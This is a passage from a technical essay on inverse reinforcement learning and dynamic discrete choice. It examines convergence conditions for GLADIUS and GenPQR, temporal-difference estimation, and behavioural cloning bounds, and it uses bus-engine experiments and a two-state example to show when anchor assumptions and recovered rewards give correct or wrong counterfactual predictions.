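The proof that Q* is the only minimiser doesn't show that an algorithm will reach it. The Bellman term is not convex in Q, so gradient descent could in principle stop at a point that is not the minimum. Kang and colleagues rule this out with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. A function g with lowest value g_min satisfies it if, for some c > 0,

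½ ‖∇g‖² ≥ c (g − g_min)

at every point. The gradient can then be zero only at a global minimum, even if the function is not convex.

The condition holds here because the two terms of the criterion govern different parts of Q. Adding a constant to all Q values in a state leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the slope of R in that direction comes from the Bellman term alone. In the example, let B_L and B_R be the residuals for switching out of L and R. The slopes with respect to the levels of Q in L and R are zero only if

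0.34 B_L = ½ × 0.02 B_R and 0.02 B_R = ½ × 0.34 B_L.

Substituting one equation into the other gives B_L = B_L/4, so both residuals are zero. The Bellman term then has no slope in any direction, so the likelihood must also be at its maximum. A point with zero gradient is therefore Q*. The general proof uses the same argument and relies on β < 1.

This argument treats every Q value as a free parameter. If Q is a parametric function instead, the gradient step must still be able to change the Q values at all the sampled states independently. Formally, let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of those Q values with respect to the parameters. The smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ must stay above some positive number throughout a bounded region that contains the starting point, all the iterates and the minimisers. A similar condition applies to ζ.

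### The guarantee and its limits

These are the main conditions behind the convergence rates that Kang and colleagues report. The root-mean-square error of Q, weighted by the expert's occupancies, has a statistical part that shrinks as N^(−1/2) in the number of observations and an optimisation part that shrinks as T^(−1/4) in the number of gradient steps. Halving the statistical part takes four times as much data, and halving the optimisation part takes 16 times as many steps. The optimisation part shrinks more slowly if the step sizes are too small relative to the curvature of the problem.

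The class of functions must contain Q*, a condition called realisability. If it doesn't, no function in the class minimises both terms of the criterion, and the estimate depends on how the analyst weights them.

The bound also contains a constant, which can be large, that converts an excess in the criterion into an error in Q. In the example, a function that is too high by 0.5 in L and by 1 in R has a root-mean-square error of 0.7, but it raises the criterion by only 0.011 because its one nonzero residual is for the switch out of R, which has an occupancy of 0.02. The constant must therefore be at least 0.49/0.011, or about 44, so the data determine the level of Q* only weakly even though Q* is identified.

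Neural networks satisfy the Jacobian condition if they are wide enough. As a network gets wider, its outputs become almost linear in its parameters within any fixed distance of the starting point, so the Jacobian hardly changes while the parameters stay in that region. The theorem therefore covers very wide networks whose parameters move little in training. The networks in Kang and colleagues' experiments, however, had two hidden layers of ten units each. Their largest problem had 100 extra state variables and about 80,000 distinct states in the training data. The network for that problem had little more than a thousand parameters, so it couldn't move some 160,000 Q values independently, and the theorem does not explain its performance.

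With continuous states, each anchor state may appear only once in the data. The condition on ζ makes it flexible enough to fit any targets at the sampled pairs, so the best-fitting ζ would then equal the observed V_Q(s') at every anchor state. The correction would be zero, leaving the biased criterion. The appendix groups the data by state, and its empirical residual for a state seen once is the temporal-difference error. The likelihood has a similar problem, because it is highest when the only recorded action in a state has probability 1, which no finite Q function can produce.

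The correction requires a ζ that averages over similar states. A smaller network, a penalty on the weights or early stopping can provide this, but the conditions of the optimisation proof then no longer hold. The proof's lower bound on c also shrinks as the number of distinct sampled states grows, although the theorem treats c as a constant. The proof's conditions seem to fit a finite environment with many visits to each state better than the high-dimensional problems GLADIUS is intended for.

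### One classification and a few regressions

The bias arises because the next state's value changes together with the function that the analyst is fitting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* avoids this by holding the next state's value fixed during each regression. The method, which a later revision names GenPQR, also accepts a broader kind of outside information than an anchor. The analyst specifies a distribution μ(a|s) over actions and a function g(s) such that

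Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) in every state.

An anchor is the special case in which μ puts all its weight on one action. The analyst might instead know the expert's average reward in each state, for example from a second dataset that records states and outcomes but not actions. Then μ is the expert's policy.

By the shaping theorem, the reward must have the form ln π*(a|s) + V*(s) − β E[V*(s')]. Averaging this over μ and setting the result equal to g(s) gives

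V*(s) = g(s) − Σ_a μ(a|s) ln π*(a|s) + β E_μ[V*(s')],

where E_μ means that μ chooses the action. With the signs reversed, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that follows μ and receives the reward ln π*(a|s) − g(s). Its value function is −V*. The inverse problem thus becomes the evaluation of a known policy under a known reward, which takes three steps.

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities to get ln π̂(a|s).
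2. Start with F = 0. For each transition, compute the target ln π̂(a|s) − g(s) + β Σ_b μ(b|s') F(s',b), and regress these targets on (s,a) to get a new F. Repeat.
3. Set V(s) = −Σ_b μ(b|s) F(s,b). The estimated Q function is ln π̂(a|s) + V(s), and the estimated reward is F(s,a) + V(s) + g(s).

The targets are noisy because each uses a single next state. But their variance depends only on the previous F, so it adds the same amount to every candidate's loss and doesn't affect which one fits best.

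Here are the results for the original example, with switching as the anchor and exact choice probabilities.

| State | Action | F after one regression | F after three | F in the limit | Reward | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | −0.69 | −1.73 | −2.08 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| L | switch | −0.69 | −2.25 | −2.77 | 0 | 2.08 |
| R | stay | −0.06 | −1.62 | −2.14 | 2.01 | 4.09 |
| R | switch | −2.77 | −3.81 | −4.16 | 0 | 1.39 |

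The fitted function F contains the missing state values, although it is not Q* itself. Its error at least halves with each regression and is below 0.005 after ten regressions.

The paper proves that the error in the reward is at most a multiple of the error in F plus a larger multiple of the error in ln π̂. The multiples grow with β and with the mismatch between μ and the expert's behaviour, including the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π*(a|s). In the example this ratio is 16, because μ always chooses the anchor, while π* chooses it with probability 1/16 in R. With the expert's occupancies as the data distribution, the bound allows an error in ln π̂ to grow about 27-fold. If the analyst instead knew the expert's average reward in each state (0.35 in L and 1.89 in R), the factor would be 4.

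After K repeated regressions, the error in F consists of a term that shrinks like β^K, a statistical term, and a term that measures how well the function class suits the equation. The last term vanishes if the class is Bellman complete, which means inserting any of its functions into the right side of the equation gives another function in the class. Bellman completeness is a stronger requirement than realisability. If it holds and both the classifier and the regression have fixed complexity, the total error is of order N^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. The bound also contains the inverse square root of the smallest action probability, so estimation remains difficult when the expert almost never takes some action.

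Compared with GLADIUS, the method replaces one difficult optimisation with a series of standard ones. In return, it asks more of the function class.

### Temporal-difference estimation in econometrics

Econometricians had already used fixed targets for this purpose. Adusumilli and Eckardt's *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2019) starts from the expected reward counts and entropy bonuses that Hotz and Miller's method requires. Each of these quantities satisfies a linear equation of the form

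f(s,a) = x(s,a) + β E[f(s',a')],

where a' is the expert's next action. A record of consecutive steps contains both s' and a', so the analyst can learn f without a transition model. The reward formula must still identify the reward.

Kang describes two versions. The first, linear semi-gradient learning, writes f as a weighted sum of chosen basis functions. For each transition, it moves f(s,a) towards the target x(s,a) + βf(s',a'), ignoring the target's own dependence on the weights (hence "semi-gradient"). This avoids the double-sampling bias because the random target never multiplies its own gradient. The second, approximate value iteration, fits f by repeated regression, much as GenPQR does, and allows nonlinear functions.

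Semi-gradient learning finds an f whose residual is uncorrelated with every basis function, which is a weaker condition than a residual of zero. If the basis functions can't represent the true f, the result also differs from the closest function they can represent, an error called projection bias. In the example, the expected discounted number of stays in L has true values of 1.34, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.34. If the only basis function is a constant, the closest constant, weighted by the expert's occupancies, is 0.48, but semi-gradient learning solves f = 0.34 + f/2 and returns 0.68.

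Repeated regression can fail more badly. Suppose the analyst tries to solve the anchor equations, V(L) = ln 2 + V(R)/2 and V(R) = ln 16 + V(L)/2, by regression on the expert's switches, using functions of the form V(L) = θ and V(R) = 4θ. With the occupancies 0.34 and 0.02 as weights, each regression gives

new θ = ln 2 + (12/11) × old θ.

θ starts at zero and grows without limit (0.69, 1.45, 2.27, ...), even though the data are unlimited and every regression is exact. A common remedy in deep reinforcement learning is a target network, a frozen copy of the network that supplies the targets. Kang concludes that this does not solve the problem, and in this example the targets are already fixed during each regression.

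Kang and colleagues therefore mark approximate value iteration as unstable. The example diverges because it evaluates a policy that always switches, using data from an expert that rarely leaves R. Adusumilli and Eckardt evaluate the expert's own policy on the expert's own data, which is safer. By the flow equation, the distribution of the next pair (s',a') is at most 1/β times the occupancy measure, so each round of exact linear regression shrinks the root-mean-square distance to the method's solution by a factor of at least √β. The same reasoning shows that projection bias can raise the error to at most 1/√(1 − β) times that of the closest available function, which is 1.4 times for β = 1/2 and 10 times for β = 0.99. These guarantees don't cover neural networks, even on the expert's own data, because fitting a network is not a linear projection. GenPQR with a rarely chosen anchor is closer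 to the example that diverges, and it relies on Bellman completeness to exclude function classes like the one in that example.

In the same example, minimising the squared residual, as GLADIUS is designed to do, gives a finite answer, θ = −0.07. That answer is poor because no function of this form fits the true values, 2.77 and 4.16. If the anchor rewards put the true values in the ratio 1 to 4, minimising the squared residual would find them exactly, but repeated regression would still diverge unless it started at those values.

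## When does the wrong Q function cause errors in practice?

Getting the level of Q wrong in each state does not matter if an analyst only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment. It causes errors when the analyst uses Q, or the reward computed from it, to predict what the expert would do under certain kinds of changed conditions.

### Copying the expert

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied behavioural cloning that maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest likelihood also gives the best-fitting distribution of trajectories. Suppose the expert's policy is one of M candidates. With n recorded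 trajectories, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ_τ [ √p̂(τ) − √p*(τ) ]² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n,

where p̂(τ) and p*(τ) are the probabilities of trajectory τ under the cloned policy and the expert's. The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that do not overlap. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 trajectories, it is at most 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence. The bound contains no reward and no Q function, and the expert need not be optimal for any reward.

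Two policies with nearly the same distribution of trajectories also collect nearly the same total of any bounded reward, including the true reward, which the analyst cannot see. The size of the difference depends on the length of the task. Foster and colleagues showed that the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with the length if the expert is deterministic, each step's reward is at most 1, and the set of candidate policies does not grow with the length. Earlier analyses had suggested that it grows with the square of the length because small copying errors compound. Foster and colleagues also proved that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the expert randomises, as a softmax expert does, even if the learner can question the expert during training. Copying can take many demonstrations, but it never requires knowing the level of Q.

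Kang and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with IQ-Learn and with GLADIUS, their own method for recovering Q*, on three standard control tasks. All three methods matched the expert on CartPole, even with one demonstration. On Lunar Lander, where the learner has to land a spacecraft, GLADIUS reached 107 per cent of the expert's score with one demonstration, cloning 103 and IQ-Learn 84. With 15 demonstrations, all three reached 106 or 107. They conclude that cloning consistently does best at imitation, which is too strong, since GLADIUS was ahead on Lunar Lander with one and with three demonstrations. But the results do support the weaker claim that a method can imitate well without recovering Q*.

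The Google Maps system mentioned at the start goes a little beyond copying. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) trained a reward for every road segment by comparing how often drivers and the model used it. They then used the reward to find the best route for each new request, including those for other destinations. On held-out trips, the system exactly matched about 50 per cent of driving routes, up from about 43 per cent.

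The paper notes that many rewards can produce the same trips, but state-wise shifts cause no errors here. The model is deterministic and has no discounting, so the corresponding reward shaping adds the same total to every route between the same two points. The ranking of routes therefore stays the same for any destination.

A change to the map could be a bigger problem. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which never closes. The fitted model compensated with a large bonus for the gated segment, so the bonus mostly reflects the database error, not drivers' preferences. If somebody corrected the database without refitting the model, the bonus would presumably make the road look too attractive.

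### Changes that a wrong Q function still predicts correctly

Economists call a prediction about changed conditions a counterfactual. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which counterfactuals have the same answer for every reward that fits the data. These include changes that add a known amount to the reward, as earlier economists had already shown for several classes of model.

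If the analyst adds the same bonus to two rewards that fit the same behaviour, the rewards still differ only by shaping, so by the shaping theorem they still lead to the same policy.

Suppose that in the two-state example the reward for staying in L rises by ln 3.75, or 1.32. Under the true reward, staying now gives ln 7.5 in both states and switching gives 0. The states are now symmetric and have equal values, so the expert stays with probability 7.5/8.5 = 0.88 in each. The second expert constructed earlier behaves like the first but has different rewards. After the same increase, its values are ln 72.25 in L and ln 18.06 in R, and it also stays with probability 0.88 in both states.

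Even a cloned policy is enough to make this prediction if the payment is a known addition to the reward and the analyst knows the transition law. The policy's log-probabilities, ln π*(a|s), are a reward that fits the expert's behaviour. Adding the payment to them and solving the soft Bellman equation again gives 0.88. Under the same conditions, IQ-Learn's reward is also enough if its policy matches the expert's. Kang and colleagues write that cloning offers no principled way to predict the effect of new incentives, such as a firm's monetary incentives. This is true of a cloned policy used without recalculating it for the new reward.

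"Known" has to mean known in the units of the reward. A payment in dollars has to be converted to those units, and the expert's behaviour under constant prices may not reveal the conversion rate. The expert may also respond to the payment by going to states missing from the record, and neither reward provides information about those states.

Removing an action is harmless for the same reason a fixed payment is. The two rewards still differ by shaping on the actions that remain. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that further conditions apply if removing the action also removes some states.

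### Changes that it gets wrong

The result is different when the expert's patience changes. If the expert starts to ignore the future (β = 0), it stays with probability 2/3 in L and 0.88 in R under the true reward, as in the earlier example with a discount of zero. Under the second expert's reward, the predicted probabilities are 1/2 and 0.94.

The last two probabilities are the ones already in the record, because the second expert never had a reason to look ahead. The real expert switched out of L half the time only because R was worth more, so once it stops caring about the future, it prefers to stay. IQ-Learn's reward gives an even worse prediction in L. It puts the probability of staying at 0.46, so the analyst would predict that the expert stays less often than before, when it would actually stay more often.

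The table gives the probabilities of staying in L and in R for this and some other changes.

| Change | True reward | Second expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.94 | 0.50, 0.94 |
| Add 1.32 to the reward for staying in L | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88 |
| Set β to 0 | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.94 |
| Make every attempt to switch fail | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.94 |
| Halve the cost of leaving R | 0.50, 0.94 | 0.49, 0.89 |
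| Make staying in L pay the same as staying in R | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.71, 0.92 |

If every attempt to switch fails, both actions leave the expert in its current state, so the value of the next state does not affect the choice. The choice probabilities are therefore the same as for β = 0, although the expert is as patient as before. When the transition law changes, as it does here, the prediction generally depends on which reward the analyst has picked.

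An analyst can predict the effect of halving a cost only if they know how large the cost is. Leaving R costs nothing under the true reward, so halving the cost changes nothing. Under the second expert's reward, leaving costs ln 4, and a subsidy covering half of it would nearly double the probability of leaving, from 0.06 to 0.11.

If the true reward is known, the last row describes the same policy change as the second row, since the gap between the two rewards for staying is 1.32. An analyst using the second expert's reward would calculate a gap of 0.63 and predict that the expert stays in L with probability 0.71. A prediction that is safe when a change is stated as a fixed amount can therefore be unsafe when the same change is stated relative to another reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that, except in special cases, the effect of giving one group of agents the payoffs of another cannot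 be determined from the data.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the data can be enough to predict how agents will behave after a change but not how much better off they will be. In an earlier example, if the discount rises to 3/4 and each intended move goes wrong with probability 1/6, the expert's policy stays the same for every possible reward. But the value of starting in L rises by 3.47 under the true reward and by 2.77 under the second expert's reward.

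### What a false anchor does

Anchor actions prevent these errors, but only if their assumed rewards are true. Suppose the recorded expert is the second one, whose reward for switching is ln 2 in L and −ln 4 in R, but the analyst assumes it is 0 in both. The analyst then recovers the first expert's reward from the anchor theorem. For β = 0, the analyst predicts that the expert stays with probability 2/3 in L and 0.88 in R, but the correct probabilities are 1/2 and 0.94. IQ-Learn's prediction of 0.46 in L would have been closer.

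Kang claims in a lecture note that an anchor is only a normalisation. Kang and colleagues make a narrower claim in their paper, that an arbitrary anchor reward is justified for choosing *some* reward compatible with the expert's policy. In the same paper, they recommend using recovered rewards to predict behaviour after a change in the transition law, such as a new recommendation algorithm, but an arbitrary anchor is not good enough for that purpose.

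How wrong can an anchor be before it matters? Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a formula that answers this. List the rewards of action a in all states as a vector r_a, and those of the anchor J as r_J. Then

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, with A_a = (I − βP_a)(I − βP_J)^(−1),

where P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and b_a depends only on choice probabilities, transitions and the discount. Any error in the assumed anchor rewards reaches the other rewards through A_a. With switching as the anchor in the example, the matrix for staying is

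- 2/3 and 1/3 in the row for L
- 1/3 and 2/3 in the row for R.

Each row adds up to 1 in any environment, because the rows of P_a and P_J do. So if the anchor's reward is wrong by the same amount in every state, every reward is wrong by that amount. A common shift like this does not affect behaviour, even if the discount or the transition law changes. To predict behaviour after such a change, the analyst needs to know only how the anchor's reward varies between states.

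If the true reward for switching is a_L in L and a_R in R, but the analyst assumes 0 for both, the predicted log-odds of staying at β = 0 are wrong by (a_L − a_R)/3 in each state, with opposite signs. For the second expert, a_L − a_R is 3 ln 2, so the error is ln 2. If the difference were 0.3, the error would be much smaller, and the analyst would predict a probability of 0.67 for staying in L when the correct one is 0.64.

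The size of the error also depends on the anchor. If the anchor is staying, the error is the full a_L − a_R, where a_L and a_R are now the errors in the assumed rewards for staying. For a general discount β, a_L − a_R is multiplied by β/(1 + β) if the anchor is switching and by β/(1 − β) if it is staying. At β = 0.99, these multipliers are about 0.5 and 99. The multiplier is larger for staying because the expert remains in the same state and the same reward error recurs at every step, whereas switching alternates between the states and lets the errors partly cancel.

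When a manager decides whether to replace a bus engine, a constant anchor reward for replacement seems reasonable, since a new engine costs about the same whatever the mileage of the old one. An analyst who set this cost to 0 would still correctly predict how a more patient manager would behave, but not how the manager would respond to a subsidy that pays half the cost.

Other anchors are less plausible. In models of firms that enter and leave a market, economists often set either the firm's fixed costs or its scrap value, the money it gets back on leaving, to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated such a market. Setting fixed costs to zero makes the estimated profits too high. The estimated entry costs and scrap values must then also be too high, because otherwise the model would predict that more firms enter and stay. The predicted effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of the entry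 cost is then far too large, with firms entering and leaving repeatedly to profit from it. Setting the scrap value to zero instead can make the estimated entry cost negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy may then have the wrong sign. Kalouptsidi had earlier used prices of new and scrapped cargo ships to show that entry costs and scrap values both vary dramatically with the state of the market, so no constant would have approximated either well.

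Their second application uses real data on whether American landowners plant crops. An earlier model by Scott had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero, for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added the resale prices of farmland, which they treat as a measure of V*. This fixes the level of Q in a different way, because the choice probabilities don't determine V*. The method relies on assumptions about the land market, but it let them test Scott's assumption that those switching costs were zero, which they rejected.

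The model predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns with or without the assumption that the data rejected. But the assumption reversed the predicted response to a rise in the cost of replanting, for example from a tax on fertiliser.

Assuming a formula for the reward can also help. Many studies predict the effect of more volatile market conditions, which is a change in the transition law. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that the reward formulas used in most of these studies are enough to determine the prediction, provided the formulas are correct.

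An analyst who can't defend an exact anchor may be able to defend a range. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2020) develops methods for computing the range of predictions compatible with the data and with weaker assumptions. In the example, suppose the analyst knows only that the rewards for switching in L and R differ by at most 0.5. The probability that the impatient expert stays in L is then between 0.63 and 0.70. This range rules out the second expert's 0.50 and IQ-Learn's 0.46.

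### The bus-engine experiments

Kang and colleagues tested how accurately several methods recover rewards in a simulated version of Rust's bus-engine problem. Mileage ranges from 1 to 20, and each bus starts at 1 and runs for 100 periods. In every period, the manager either keeps the engine, at a cost equal to the current mileage, or replaces it at a cost of 5. Keeping it adds 1, 2, 3 or 4 to the mileage with equal probability, and replacing it resets the mileage to 1. The discount factor is 0.95.

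GLADIUS, IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning used small neural networks and had no information about the transition probabilities. SAmQ, a 2023 method that groups similar states, also lacked this information. Rust's nested fixed point and the offline maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues received the exact transition probabilities and the correct linear formula for the reward. The table shows the average percentage error in the estimated rewards, weighted by how often the expert makes each choice.

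| Buses | GLADIUS | Rust | Zeng and colleagues | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 114 | 81 |
| 250 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 113 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | ran out of memory | 119 | 46 |

IQ-Learn's error barely changes when the data grow a hundredfold. We should expect this from a method whose levels come from a penalty rather than from the expert, since error from sampling noise would shrink with more data. Reporting a reward of 0 for every choice would have scored 100, slightly better than IQ-Learn. Cloning improves, but its objective doesn't determine the levels either, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

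GLADIUS is given the reward of the anchor action, while IQ-Learn and cloning are not, so the comparison is not purely between algorithms. The description of the experiment does not name the anchor. It was probably replacement, since GLADIUS estimates that reward almost perfectly at every mileage, even where the tabulated data contain a single example. Replacements make up about 43 per cent of the choices in the paper's table for 1,000 buses, so a large part of the score would then concern a reward that GLADIUS had been given. A more informative test would supply the same anchor to a cloned policy, as GenPQR does.

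The anchor may also explain why GLADIUS beats methods that are given the transition law and the correct formula. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the data, which mostly come from low mileages. But Rust's method has to estimate the replacement cost, and its estimate with 50 buses was 4.81. If GLADIUS started with the correct value of 5, it had an advantage unrelated to its use of neural networks.

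Small errors in the estimated rewards can lead to larger errors in Q. With 50 buses, Rust's estimate of the replacement reward is off by 0.19, but the estimate of Q* for replacement is off by 2.3, because the reward error recurs in every later period. GLADIUS's estimate of the same Q value is off by 0.5.

The high-dimensional version adds as many as 100 variables to the state. Each is random noise that affects neither the rewards nor the mileage, but the methods are not given this information. All of these tests used 1,000 buses.

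| Added variables | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 112 | 151 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 192 | 171 |
| 20 | 6.1 | not available | 180 | 180 |
| 50 | 9.8 | not available | 282 | 205 |
| 100 | 11.4 | not available | 321 | 289 |

An error of 11 per cent is impressive for a state space far too large to list, where methods that need a full transition model could not run. Still, the experiment doesn't test whether the method can learn a reward that depends on 100 variables, which is harder than ignoring noise.

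The averages also give little weight to rare states. A manager following the optimal policy almost always replaces the engine before the mileage gets high. The manager would keep it about 7 times in 10,000 at mileage 10. The paper's tables contain no case of an engine kept at that mileage, so every estimate of the reward for doing so is an extrapolation. These are the estimated rewards for keeping the engine.

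| Mileage | True reward | GLADIUS, 50 buses | GLADIUS, 1,000 buses | Rust, 50 buses | Rust, 1,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.07 | −1.00 | −0.97 | −1.01 |
| 5 | −5 | −4.88 | −4.97 | −4.83 | −5.06 |
| 7 | −7 | −8.41 | −6.77 | −6.76 | −7.08 |
| 10 | −10 | −13.68 | −9.36 | −9.65 | −10.12 |

Beyond mileage 5, the cost estimated by the GLADIUS network trained on 50 buses rises in an almost straight line, but by 1.76 per unit of mileage instead of the correct 1. With 1,000 buses, the estimated cost rises a little too slowly, by about 0.86 per unit.

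Rare states matter because a change in conditions can make them common. Kang and colleagues report errors in rewards and did not test predictions, but we can use their estimates to make a simple prediction. Suppose the price of a new engine doubles from 5 to 10 and the manager considers only immediate rewards. At mileage 10, both options would then cost 10, so the manager should keep the engine half the time. The GLADIUS estimates put this probability at 2 per cent with 50 buses and 66 per cent with 1,000. Rust's method gives 54 and 48 per cent. It extrapolates well because it assumes that maintenance cost is proportional to mileage, which is true in the simulation. If real maintenance costs rose faster at high mileages, Rust's method would make a similar mistake, and we could not detect it from data that included no old engines.
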